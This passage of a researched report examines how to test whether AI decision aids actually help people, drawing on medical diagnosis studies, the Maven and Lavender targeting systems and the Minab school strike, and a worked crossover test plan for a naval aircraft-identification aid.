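The trial's chatbots are now more than two years old. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but thought it unclear whether real users would benefit. Two prominent studies from 2026 confirm the improvement on benchmarks, but neither was designed to determine whether users benefit.

In April, *Science* published a study by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026), an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors at diagnosing patients and managing their care. The study included real cases from an emergency department, which makes it stronger evidence about the model than exam questions can provide. But it compares the model with doctors and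 does not show how doctors would perform with the model's help.

In October, Microsoft announced the second study, also published in *Science*, as *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). It tested an AI system called MAI-DxO against doctors who did not use the system.

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier account of the work. The test uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to one diagnosis. A separate language model, the "Gatekeeper", holds the case file and reveals only what the doctor or AI asks for. Another model grades the diagnosis, and the researchers add up the price of the tests. In MAI-DxO, a single language model plays five doctors who debate each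 step. One of them looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and another objects to expensive tests that would reveal little.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the October results:

| Who diagnosed | Difficult journal cases | Emergency department cases |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without references | 22% | Not reported |
| Doctors with textbooks and online references | 36% | 47% (references not specified) |
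| MAI-DxO | 83% | 80% |
| Doctors using MAI-DxO | Not tested | Not tested |

Letting doctors consult references raised their score by 14 points, so a human baseline can depend heavily on which tools the testers allow. The 21 doctors in the 2025 experiment got only 20% of the cases right, but they were not allowed to use search engines, other online medical sources or language models, partly because they could have found the published cases online. They were also all generalists, who would normally refer such cases to specialists. The Air Force's DASH-3 crews were similarly disadvantaged by having to work without their usual systems.

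The doctors would probably do much better with MAI-DxO than they did alone. Even if they reached the right diagnosis in only 60% of the cases that the system got right, and in none of the others, they would score about 50% (0.83 × 0.60), compared with 36% with references. Beating the system itself would be much harder. If doctors corrected one in ten of its wrong diagnoses, the pair would still fall below the system's 83% if they changed more than about 2% of its right diagnoses to wrong ones.

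These are guesses, however, and the Oxford trial gives reason to distrust them. The next study, Microsoft's planned test of MAI-DxO with patients at Beth Israel, may not replace them with measurements. According to Begeek's *DxO* (2026), patients who consent will talk to the system while receiving their normal care, and researchers will then compare its recommendations with the doctors'. If the doctors make their assessments independently, as EconoTimes reports, the study will again show which of the two does better alone.

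The Beth Israel study will still fill an important gap, because the Gatekeeper is a kind of simulated patient. Doctors who reviewed 508 of its responses flagged only eight as potentially problematic, and none gave away the diagnosis. But the Gatekeeper answers in clinical language from a complete file, while more than half of the Oxford users whose conversations the researchers read closely left something out of their first message. MAI-DxO asks its own questions, which may recover much of what patients forget to mention, and testing it with real patients will show how much.

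The journal cases also included no patients who were healthy or had a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system finds a disease that isn't there. Similarly, testing a military aircraft-identification aid only on hostile aircraft would not show whether it would label airliners hostile.

Replacing the underlying model can also change the results in ways a tester could not predict from the old results and the new model's release date. Begeek reports that GPT-5 with a simple prompt got 78.9% of the journal cases right, and MAI-DxO added just over four percentage points. The newer GPT-5.5 got about 72% with a simple prompt but almost 87% inside MAI-DxO. On emergency cases, MAI-DxO made almost no difference to either model's accuracy.

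### An aid tested on hospital wards

Researchers can test the pair on real patients by giving staff the aid for some patients and comparing the results with usual care. Columbia University researchers did this with CONCERN, an early-warning system that alerts staff to patients who may be getting worse. It builds on nurses' skill at noticing subtle changes, such as unusual pallor. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports that patients monitored by CONCERN were roughly 25% more likely to move to intensive care.

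That figure alone doesn't show whether the extra transfers helped patients whom staff would otherwise have reached too late or were false alarms that filled beds. Sarah Rossetti, who led the study, says that combining nurses' expertise with AI produces insights "that save lives", and deaths are the better measure of whether it does. Testers of a warship's aid should be just as careful with a rise in radio warnings to aircraft, which could mean that the crew was more alert or that it was bothering more airliners.

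A ward trial like this shows whether the whole arrangement helps under normal conditions. It is less suited to testing what happens when the aid is badly wrong, because researchers cannot ethically give false reassurance on purpose about a patient who may be dying. They need recorded or simulated cases to test that.

### Joint activity testing

Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) tested nursing students and nurses on recorded cases. Their method, joint activity testing, varies the AI's accuracy from case to case and plots how well the person and AI perform together. Participants did better with good predictions than they did unaided, and worse with misleading ones.

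In a hypothetical experiment, nurses review patient records with the help of an AI that estimates each patient's risk. The nurses don't know that these patients were about to have an emergency. The testers choose cases in which the quality of the AI's estimates ranges from very good to very bad, and other nurses review the same cases without the AI.

| AI's risk estimate | Share of emergencies on this ward | Recognized by nurses alone | Recognized by nurses with AI | Change |
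|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 75% | 90% | +15 |
| 60% | 15% | 70% | 76% | +6 |
| 30% | 10% | 65% | 55% | −10 |
| 5% | 5% | 65% | 35% | −30 |

When each kind of case is weighted by how common it is, the AI helps nurses recognize an average of about nine more emergencies in every hundred. But when the AI is confidently wrong, nurses miss 30 more emergencies in every hundred than they would without it.

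The detailed results also help predict what will happen elsewhere. Suppose another ward has sicker patients, and the AI's estimates there fall into the four rows 40%, 20%, 20% and 20% of the time. The same changes would then add up to a loss of about one emergency per hundred. A hospital that knew only the nine-point average could not predict this loss.

Splitting results into *s* and *c* is a similar method with only two categories, right and wrong. Two are enough for an aid that displays "hostile" or "not hostile". A finer scale is better for an aid that gives a probability, because a nurse has some reason to worry at an estimate of 30% but almost none at 5%. However, testers then need enough cases at each point on the scale. With only one or two cases per row, they could mistake the effect of an unusually difficult patient for an effect of the AI.

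The forecast for the second ward also assumes that nurses react to a given estimate the same way wherever they work, which may not be true. Nurses on the first ward see good estimates most of the time and may stop checking them, while nurses on the second may learn to distrust the estimates they see. Testers can check for this difference by giving two groups the same misleading cases, one group after a long run of good estimates and the other after a mixed run.

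### How typical these results are

In their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came in decision-making tasks, while gains were significantly greater in content-creation tasks.

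As in the average experiment, people with chatbots in the Oxford trial did worse than the chatbots alone. But they also did worse than the control group at naming conditions, whereas in *AutoAnalysis*, the same team's 2026 review, people with AI beat people alone on average. The Oxford gap was about 0.3 standard deviations, using the usual conversion from the odds ratio of 1.76 (ln 1.76 × √3 ÷ π ≈ 0.31). The control group's search engines may explain much of the difference, because "people alone" in many experiments have no help of any kind.

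In *AutoAnalysis*, which includes newer kinds of AI, the pair still performed worse than the better of the model and the person alone. The gap was somewhat larger than in the other review, but the two reviews cover different experiments, so this does not show that people have become worse at using AI.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzes all 74 studies behind the 2024 review. Pairs tended to do better in studies where participants learned how their decisions had turned out, although the evidence was tentative. AI explanations were associated with better results than either member achieved alone when participants also got this feedback, and with worse results when they did not. A plausible reason is that people can only learn which explanations to believe by finding out which ones accompanied wrong answers.

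But the studies also differed in many other ways, including their tasks and AI systems, and any of these differences could have produced the pattern. The paper calls for experiments that vary feedback directly. In a simple version, two groups of officers would practice with the same aid and explanations, but only one group would learn the right answers afterward. Both groups would then take a test on new contacts that include seeded errors.

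### From patients to aircraft

Some of these findings depend very little on medicine. A planning officer describing a problem to a chatbot can leave out the one tanker under repair, just as a patient can leave out a stiff neck. The officer can then choose the wrong plan from three that all read well. Conversational military aids are therefore likely to lose information in the same two places as the Oxford chatbots. An aircraft-identification aid avoids most of the first loss because it gets its data from radar rather than from the officer's description, but the officer can still overlook or reject a correct label.

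The size of the losses may differ for officers, who have training in their job and can practice with the aid, while the Oxford participants were members of the public facing an unfamiliar problem. In the aircraft experiments by Horowitz, Kahn and Samotin, cadets dropped a right answer because of wrong advice less than half as often as civilians did. But the radiologists who gained nothing from AI were also trained professionals, so expertise in the task does not guarantee skill in using the aid.

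Time pressure could make military results worse. The doctors in Microsoft's 2025 experiment had no time limit and spent 11.8 minutes on each case, and the Oxford participants could exchange as many messages as they liked. A watch officer may have only a minute to decide. Doctors can also often learn from a biopsy or the patient's recovery whether a diagnosis was right, while Patriot crews fired so rarely in 2003 that they had almost no chance to learn from real decisions. If feedback matters as much as the reanalysis suggests, armed forces will have to provide it in simulators.

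Military crews may gain more from aids that help them create something than from aids that help them decide. Identifying an aircraft is a decision, the kind of task in which pairs have tended to do worse than the better partner alone. Building a course of action is creative, and a crew that reworks a draft plan may improve on both its own ideas and the software's. A crew that only approves one of ten finished plans is making a decision, even though the software has done creative work.

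Medicine also has no equivalent of an enemy who studies the aid and adapts to it. An air force that learns which flight paths the software labels harmless can start using them, so cases that are rare in peacetime recordings could become common in the first week of a war. Military testers should therefore measure performance on misleading cases separately and recalculate average performance assuming those cases are common.

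## Maven and Lavender: what wartime use shows

Armed forces already use decision aids to choose whom and what to attack. The US Maven Smart System puts satellite pictures, drone video and intelligence reports on one map and suggests targets. According to officers who spoke to journalists, Israel's Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. In both cases, a person approves the target. Officials cite wartime results as evidence that Maven works, while critics cite civilian deaths as evidence that such aids are dangerous. Very little of the evidence on either side shows what the same people would have decided without the aid.

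### From a yellow box to a strike

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the version now in use. Computer-vision models search satellite and drone images and draw a yellow box around each possible target, and an analyst checks the label. An operator can then select a target, compare the time, distance and fuel for each unit that could strike it, order the strike and watch the result, all on the same screen. Language models help users search documents and draft possible plans.

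Every target needs human vetting and approval, whether or not AI suggested it, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). The approval usually comes from a three-star commander.

| Step | What the software provides | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Boxes and labels on images | Analysts confirm or correct the labels |
| Nomination | Suggested targets, coordinates and priorities | Staff put targets forward |
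| Approval | A digital request that moves up the chain of command | Legal advisers review it and a commander decides |
| Strike | A ranked list of units that could carry it out | An operator chooses one and sends the order |
| Assessment | Analysis of the damage | Analysts examine the result |

People can therefore stop a bad target at several points, but extra approvals may add little protection beyond the first. If every reviewer reads the same file and nothing in it contradicts the label, they could all approve a wrong nomination. Similarly, the second Patriot battery's report of the same false missile added little to the first battery's report.

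### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known evidence for Maven comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps practiced finding and striking targets, at first in simulations and later with live ammunition. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that the corps used about 20 people to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff.

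Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors who had worked on Maven, and observed one development exercise in June 2023. The brief does not cite a document for the staffing comparison or specify which performance measure the corps matched. The 2003 cell was fighting a real enemy, while the corps was in an exercise. The two headcounts may also cover different jobs, since the 20 people relied on engineers, data suppliers and other staff outside their cell.

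Maven may well have saved a lot of labor, because even if the comparison is wrong by a factor of ten, the corps needed far fewer people. But the comparison doesn't measure how often the cell chose the wrong target. An exercise is a good place to measure that, because the organizers know what every target is. The corps could have run the same scenario with and without Maven and scored the decisions.

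One encouraging finding from the interviews was that operators switched off algorithms when they noticed that accuracy had dropped. Soldiers also worked with developers on a fix after changing weather degraded one of the algorithms. This is how people with calibrated trust should behave, but the evidence covers only the failures that operators noticed.

Pentagon data published in 2024 cover Maven alone and human analysts alone, but not analysts using Maven, which a full test would also measure. According to Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. If analysts using Maven were right 95% of the time when Maven was right, they would have to be right on about 68% of its errors to match the 84% they achieved alone (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.675 = 0.84). Maven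 has improved since then, according to CSIS, so that threshold is probably lower now.

However, the analysts' 84% applies only to images that someone looks at. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. If analysts working alone can look at a tenth of the images, they will find about 8% of the targets. If Maven searches all the images and finds 60% of the targets, and analysts have time to check every box it draws and confirm 95% of the correct ones, the team will find 57%. An aid can therefore be useful for searching even if it is less accurate than a person, but this calculation does not justify trusting it to decide that a building is a military target.

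### Claims from the Iran campaign

In February 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer said Maven had helped identify targets in Iraq and Syria, the first time US officials had publicly linked it to particular strikes. Airwars, which tracks civilian harm, puts the number of targets at more than 85. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before the system existed.

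It is unclear how much of that increase came from the software. The number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are ready, and planners had been preparing target lists for years. The Washington Post reports that US forces had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March. If they hit about 1,000 on the first day, they averaged roughly 400 a day after that. The drop is consistent with commanders using up prepared targets, although weather, ammunition and fewer remaining targets could also explain it.

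Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told a Senate committee in May about a tool that converts top-secret intelligence about threats into a form that aircrews can receive (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*). He said the work took people 20 to 30 minutes and takes the tool two or three seconds. A drone flying at 200 knots covers 67 to 100 nautical miles in 20 to 30 minutes, so the old warnings could easily have arrived too late.

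Conley said his command had data indicating the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft", but gave no number. The time saved is easy to measure, but the number of aircraft saved is much harder to establish because a crew that turns away after a warning never learns whether an Iranian missile would have hit its aircraft. To estimate the number, analysts would need to know how often crews changed course, whether a working air-defense battery was in range, and how often such batteries hit aircraft that had no warning.

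Conley may be right about his tool, but it warns crews about threats and does not nominate targets. An unnecessary warning usually leads to a detour, while a wrong nomination can kill people. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticism of one military AI system may not apply to another, and praise should be generalized with the same caution.

### How much time is left for checking

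On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, Oliverio reports. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, had given the military's position in March, saying that people would always make the final decision about what to shoot and that AI could cut work that once took hours or days to seconds. Both can be true, because a person can make every final decision and still have too little time to make it well.

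Probasco reports that Army leaders want units to make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, including decisions not to strike. If a cell of 20 people shared this work equally and did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. If only four of them had authority to approve targets, each approval would get about 14 seconds. An Army officer told C4ISRNET in 2024 that passing a target in the exercises took less than a minute.

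Faster software can leave more time for checking. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analyzing it, according to CSIS. In an eight-hour shift, that left about 14 minutes for analysis. If software cut the gathering time to four hours, the analyst would have four hours for analysis, about 17 times as long. That gain would be lost if the commander raised the number of targets to match. Congress could therefore ask the Pentagon how long reviewers spent on each target before and after Maven arrived.

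### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Independent researchers have identified 157 people who died, 123 of them children, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168.

An American official told NPR in March that a preliminary US assessment had found the United States at fault for the strike on the school (Michigan Public, 2026). The Washington Post found that the building was on a US target list. It had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but a wall had separated it from the base since 2015, and satellite images showed a play area by 2017. In September, a fact-finding mission commissioned by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school was "the intended point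 of impact" and had not been hit by a stray missile (NPR, *U.N.-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran*, 2026). The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The Pentagon had still not released its own findings by then.

The most important detail for a tester is that, according to an anonymous US official who spoke to the Associated Press, one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the people developing targets did not know.

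None of these accounts establishes whether an output from Maven contributed to the strike. In March, the Washington Post reported that Maven had suggested and prioritized targets for the campaign, but a former senior official warned against assuming that it was involved in this strike, because the site was probably on an older list. Sources in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) blamed analysts who had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school. They spoke six months before the UN mission reported, when the Pentagon had not published an investigation.

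Even if outdated intelligence was to blame, Maven's role remains unclear. Maven combines information from many sources, so it could have passed on an old record's mistake along with accurate coordinates and a high priority. It may also have had nothing to do with the target. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error. Reviewers can indeed use computer vision to compare old and new images, but this could have caught the mistake only if someone requested the comparison, and his sources did not know whether anyone had.

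### Lavender and the 20-second check

In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published accounts of Lavender from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said the software scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak, it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

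According to the officers, the army approved Lavender for wide use after a test of the model alone, in which staff checked a sample of several hundred people it had marked and found about 90% of the labels correct. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. This check would catch a woman marked by mistake but would miss the kinds of error the officers described, such as marking a male police officer, a militant's brother or a man with the same name as a militant. If the 90% figure held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of the labels were wrong.

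The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The disagreement is partly about words, because software that combines records about a person and presents the result to an analyst can be a decision aid whether or not its owner calls it AI. The disagreement over checking is more important, because an independent examination is very different from a 20-second look at a person's sex.

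In February 2025 the Israeli military told the Associated Press, for a separate investigation, that its analysts used AI-enabled systems to help identify targets, and that they examined the targets independently, together with senior officers. This confirms that AI had a role in targeting, but not the scores, the error rate or the 20-second checks attributed to Lavender. An intelligence officer told the same reporters about a file in which the only incriminating evidence was a spreadsheet labeled "finals", which turned out to be a list of students taking an exam. The officer caught the mistake, but someone who read only the summary could easily have missed it.

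Twenty seconds may be enough for an analyst to confirm a decision after studying a person for a week. But the time limits what a reviewer could have read, so a log of approval times and the files each reviewer opened would do much to settle the dispute.

### Why field use cannot replace a test

A crew using an aid makes each decision only once, so when an officer approves a target that Maven suggested, nobody observes what she would have done without the suggestion. Comparing her with officers who have no aid might help, but there may be very few of them. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, reports that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. Any strikes planned without it were probably unusual in other ways too.

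Assigning access at random, as in a medical trial, would partly solve this problem. A lottery could decide which five of ten similar units get the aid first. Analysts could also study what happens when the aid breaks down for reasons unrelated to the fighting. Both methods are better than comparing this war with the last one, but both still require analysts to find out which decisions were right.

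In war, many errors are never discovered. The deaths of more than a hundred children drew reporters and a UN inquiry to Minab, but a strike on an empty warehouse that analysts had mistaken for an arms depot might draw nobody. Counts of discovered errors can therefore show a misleading trend. Suppose a force makes 40 targeting errors in one campaign and investigators find half of them. In the next campaign, it makes 100 errors, but investigators reach fewer sites and find only 10. The recorded number falls from 20 to 10 while the real number more than doubles.

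US capacity to find such errors has shrunk. The Pentagon cut the office responsible for reducing civilian harm, and a former branch chief told the Associated Press that the cut stopped the office from updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the review of the Minab intelligence was late.

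A high approval rate also doesn't show whether commanders review nominations carefully. If they approve 98% of them, analysts may have already removed nearly all the bad ones, or commanders may approve whatever reaches them. The earlier experiments on automation bias could distinguish between these explanations because the researchers knew which advice was wrong. A low approval rate is just as ambiguous, since commanders may reject a sound target because no aircraft is available.

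Testers also cannot safely plant errors throughout a live targeting system. Airport security services insert fake images of weapons into scans of real bags to see whether screeners notice them. Something similar might work for analysts checking yellow boxes, if the software removed each fake before anyone could nominate it. Putting a fake target in a commander's approval queue would be reckless, because one technical fault could turn it into a real strike. Testers therefore need a simulator for the later approvals, where mistakes do the most harm.

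### Records worth keeping

Field records can still warn of problems that a test missed or that appeared after the aid entered service. Four kinds would help most:

| Record | Problem it can reveal | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on each nomination | Approvals too fast for anyone to have read the evidence | An open file may sit unread during a phone call |
| Rejections and their reasons | Recurring errors in the aid's suggestions | Reviewers may reject sound targets too |
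| Evidence opened before approval | Targets approved without a recent image | Opening an image does not prove that anyone studied it |
| Errors found later | Kinds of mistake that reviewers fail to catch | Investigators find only some of the errors |

The reasons for rejection need to be specific. "Not approved" could mean a wrong identification, a high risk to civilians or a shortage of missiles, and only the first is clearly an error by the aid. The log should also record the software version, everything on the screen at the time and the date of each piece of intelligence. Such a log for Minab could show whether Maven had suggested the school, how old the newest image was and whether anyone had opened that image.

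These records become much more useful if a separate team reviews a random sample of decisions, including rejections. The reviewers should see the original evidence but not the aid's label or the first reviewer's decision, since either could sway them. Suppose a force approves 5,000 targets, and the team examines a random 200 of them and finds six mistakes. The estimated error rate is 3%, or about 150 mistakes among the 5,000, with a 95% range of roughly 55 to 320. A force that waited for complaints might have heard of only two or three. The team will still miss errors that don't show up in the available evidence, so the true number could be higher.

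Reviewing nominations also leaves out the targets that the aid never flagged. To estimate how many it missed, the team would have to search a random sample of images in which the software found nothing. Without that search, an aid that missed half the enemy's launchers could still have an excellent record, because the team would be checking only its nominations.

If reviewers know that supervisors are timing them, they may leave files open for a minute and approve them just as carelessly. Supervisors should therefore use the times to choose cases for review, but not set a minimum time. The recorders also have to work, which the Patriot battalion's did not on the night of the F/A-18 shootdown.

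Once investigators have established what the target was in a recorded case, testers can show the original evidence to new crews, some with the aid's suggestion and some without it. This provides the comparison between aided and unaided crews that was missing in the field, using mistakes that the aid or its operators made in war.

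## A test plan worked through for an aircraft-identification aid

To compare crews with and without an aid, a tester mainly needs recorded cases with known answers. In the plan below, the aid, the crews and the results are invented, but the research behind the choices is real. The aid labels each aircraft that a warship's radar tracks as hostile, friendly or neutral. A watch crew of four sees the label beside the track, identifies the aircraft and decides how to respond.

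*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, Bieber and colleagues, 2020), a guide for military testers, reduces test design to four steps. Testers identify the tasks the system is for, the outcomes they can measure, the conditions likely to affect those outcomes, and the cases that will let them generalize. The same steps apply to AI, but some of the usual ways of carrying them out are less reliable.

### The claim

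"The aid helps crews" is too vague to fail. A claim worth testing names the users, the conditions and the comparison:

*On a busy watch, an ordinary crew using version 3 of the aid identifies more aircraft correctly and in time than it does with its present display, and is not much worse at identifying the aircraft that the aid mislabels.*

"Ordinary crew" rules out hand-picked experts, and "version 3" means that the result expires when the software changes. "In time" requires a deadline for each track, which experts set beforehand as the last moment when a radio warning would still be useful. The final clause is needed because an aid can raise average accuracy while more of its errors go uncaught. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, build the whole approval process around explicit claims like these, each with its own evidence. They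 expect this clarity to speed up fielding because developers learn early what they must show.

### Arms, crews and tracks

The test has three arms: the crew with its present display, the crew with the aid added, and the aid alone. The aid-alone arm takes almost no extra work, since testers only have to score the aid's labels on the same tracks.

A cheaper trial on a prototype, run before the main test, could settle whether crews do better when the label appears only after they have made their own identification. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, found that people missed fewer cancers overall, with no more false alarms, when they searched an X-ray themselves before seeing the software's marks. Crews might benefit in the same way, but checking this in the main test would require a fourth arm and another session from every crew.

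Twelve crews take part, drawn from ordinary ships and with a normal spread of experience. Each judges 40 tracks with the aid and 40 without it, so each arm has 480 judgments. Both sets of 40 have the same composition:

| True identity | Tracks | Aid's label is right | Aid's label is wrong | The wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 10 | 6 | 4 | Friendly or neutral |
| Friendly | 12 | 9 | 3 | Hostile |
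| Neutral | 18 | 15 | 3 | Hostile |
| **Total** | **40** | **30** | **10** | |

The ten wrong labels are seeded errors. Testers should take them from mistakes the aid made in its model-alone test, because an invented error may be easier to spot than a real one. For each error, they record what evidence available on the ship contradicts the label and how long a crew needs to find it.

The crew's final identification counts as one judgment, however many people discussed it. An answer after the deadline counts as wrong. The software logs what the crew opened before deciding. Short questionnaires on workload and awareness help explain the scores but do not affect whether the aid passes.

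Crews learn beforehand that the aid makes mistakes, but not how many, and they do not learn the right answers until they finish. Feedback after every track would be unrealistic and could distort the results. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on searching for rare targets. People became more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, and the shift was larger in experiments where they learned after each answer whether they were right.

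### The crossover

In a crossover design, each crew works under both conditions, and testers balance the order. Here they draw lots to assign three crews to each row:

| Crews | Session 1 | Session 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Set A without the aid | Set B with the aid |
| 4–6 | Set A with the aid | Set B without the aid |
| 7–9 | Set B without the aid | Set A with the aid |
| 10–12 | Set B with the aid | Set A without the aid |

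Six crews see each track with a label and six see it without one, so if set B is slightly harder than set A, the difference affects both conditions equally.

The balanced order lets testers separate the aid's effect from the effect of practice. Suppose the aid adds 3 points to accuracy, and a session of practice in the simulator adds 4. Crews that start without the aid score 83% and then 90% with it, so the aid seems to add 7 points. Crews that start with the aid score 86% and then 87% without it, so the aid seems to lower accuracy by a point. The average of +7 and −1 is 3 points, the aid's true effect. Half the difference between them is 4 points, the effect of practice. If every crew had started without the aid, as in the Air Force's first DASH event, testers would have credited the aid with all 7 points.

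Testing each crew with and without the aid works only if practice helps equally in either order. An aid might teach crews to look at something they used to ignore, such as the match between a track and an airline route, and they would keep that habit when the aid was switched off. Crews who used the aid first would then do better without it than they otherwise would have, and the test would understate the benefit. Testers can check for this by comparing only the first sessions, six crews with the aid against six without, but that comparison is much less precise. It is better to give crews enough practice with the simulator and the aid beforehand that they have little left to learn during the test.

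### How much information 480 judgments contain

Judgments by the same crew tend to resemble one another. A crew with a sharp radar operator does well on most tracks, and a tired crew does badly on most, so the fortieth judgment from a crew tells testers less than the first judgment from a new one. Statisticians measure this resemblance with a correlation, written ρ (rho), between two judgments by the same crew in the same session. With *m* judgments per crew, the loss of information is:

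**design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ**

With 40 tracks and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.05 = 2.95. The 480 judgments therefore contain as much information as about 163 independent ones (480 / 2.95). If crews with the aid score about 77%, a tester who ignored the clustering would report a margin of error of just under 4 points, but the real margin would be at least 6.5 points.

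Adding tracks does little to solve this. Doubling them to 80 per crew gives 960 judgments but a design effect of 4.95, so the effective sample size rises only from 163 to 194 independent judgments. Even with unlimited tracks, twelve crews could not exceed 240 (12 ÷ 0.05). Doubling the crews to 24 instead, at 40 tracks each, raises it to 325.

The crossover recovers some of the loss when testers compare the two conditions, because each crew serves as its own yardstick. A crew that is always good is good in both sessions, and its skill cancels out. A bad day does not cancel out, because it affects only one session. Arnup, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the cluster randomised crossover design*, give the formula for hospital trials, where the clusters are intensive care units instead of crews. It needs a second correlation, η (eta), between judgments by the same crew in different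 sessions:

**design effect for the comparison = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ − *m* × η**

Nobody knows η before the test. Arnup and colleagues cite suggestions to set it at 0.8 of ρ or at half of ρ, and they advise caution because an optimistic guess produces a test that is too small. The choice matters a great deal. Suppose crews identify 70% of aircraft correctly and in time without the aid and 82% with it, and testers want an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level:

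| Assumed η | Design effect | Crews needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 (0.8 of ρ) | 1.35 | 9 |
| 0.025 (half of ρ) | 1.95 | 12 |
| 0 (sessions unrelated) | 2.95 | 17 |

These figures include two extra crews, which the formula adds because estimates are less certain with few clusters. A design that gave the aid to some crews and not to others would need 31 crews. A planner who treated every judgment as independent would ask for only five crews. Arnup and colleagues cite a review that found this mistake in 34% of the sample-size calculations for such trials.

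Twelve crews are therefore just enough on a cautious assumption, and losing one would leave too few. Sixteen would be safer if the navy can release them. A pilot study with three or four crews could expose faults in the scenarios, but it would give only a very rough estimate of either correlation.

In the worked example from the start, the aid raised accuracy by less than one point when late answers still counted. The calculation shows that a test with any practical number of crews would not detect a gain that small. The 12-point gain comes almost entirely from speed, so the claim must include the words "in time".

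### Errors too rare to count

The worst outcome is an order to fire on a friendly or neutral aircraft. If the true rate of this error were 1%, a test of 300 independent trials would still have about a 5% chance of producing none (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If no such order occurs in 300 trials, the test therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives the same approximate limit when no errors occur.

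One percent is a weak assurance for a ship that may encounter hundreds of airliners in a week. At a design effect of 2.95, matching the information in 300 independent trials would take about 885 judgments, or about 22 crews judging 40 tracks each.

Seeded errors make better use of the crews' time because they concentrate testing on the situation in which the aid is most likely to cause a shootdown. The aid labels a harmless aircraft hostile six times per crew, or 72 times across the twelve crews. With six such tracks per crew, the design effect is 1.25, so the 72 tracks are equivalent to about 58 independent trials. If no crew orders fire on any of them, the rate of fire orders on such tracks is probably below about 5%. If the aid mislabels one harmless aircraft in ten this way in service, the upper bound on shootdowns caused by its false alarms is about 5% of 10%, or one harmless aircraft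 in 200. Without seeding, testers would need about 600 independent judgments of harmless aircraft to reach the same bound.

A real shootdown rate of one in 200 would be far too high to accept, but the test can only rule out rates above that, and adding more crews would lower the bound slowly. The rest of the assurance has to come from a much larger test of the model alone, to show how rarely the aid calls an airliner hostile, and from a procedure that does not depend on the label, such as a compulsory radio warning. The bound also leaves out mistakes like the one aboard the Vincennes, where the crew went wrong although the computer was right. Testers have to count those separately, on the tracks that the aid labels correctly.

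### From the test score to the field

With a quarter of its labels wrong, the aid looks worse in the test than it would at sea. Leaving lateness aside for the moment, suppose the crews match the officers in the first worked example, with *s* at 92% and *c* at 30%. Their test score is:

0.75 × 0.92 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.765

If the aid is wrong only 10% of the time in service, testers can reweight the two parts to 90% and 10%, which gives the 0.858 in that example.

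They have to do the same for the crews without the aid, because the tracks the aid mislabels are often hard for people too. In the same example, unaided officers identified 60% of these tracks correctly and about 88% of the others.

| | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
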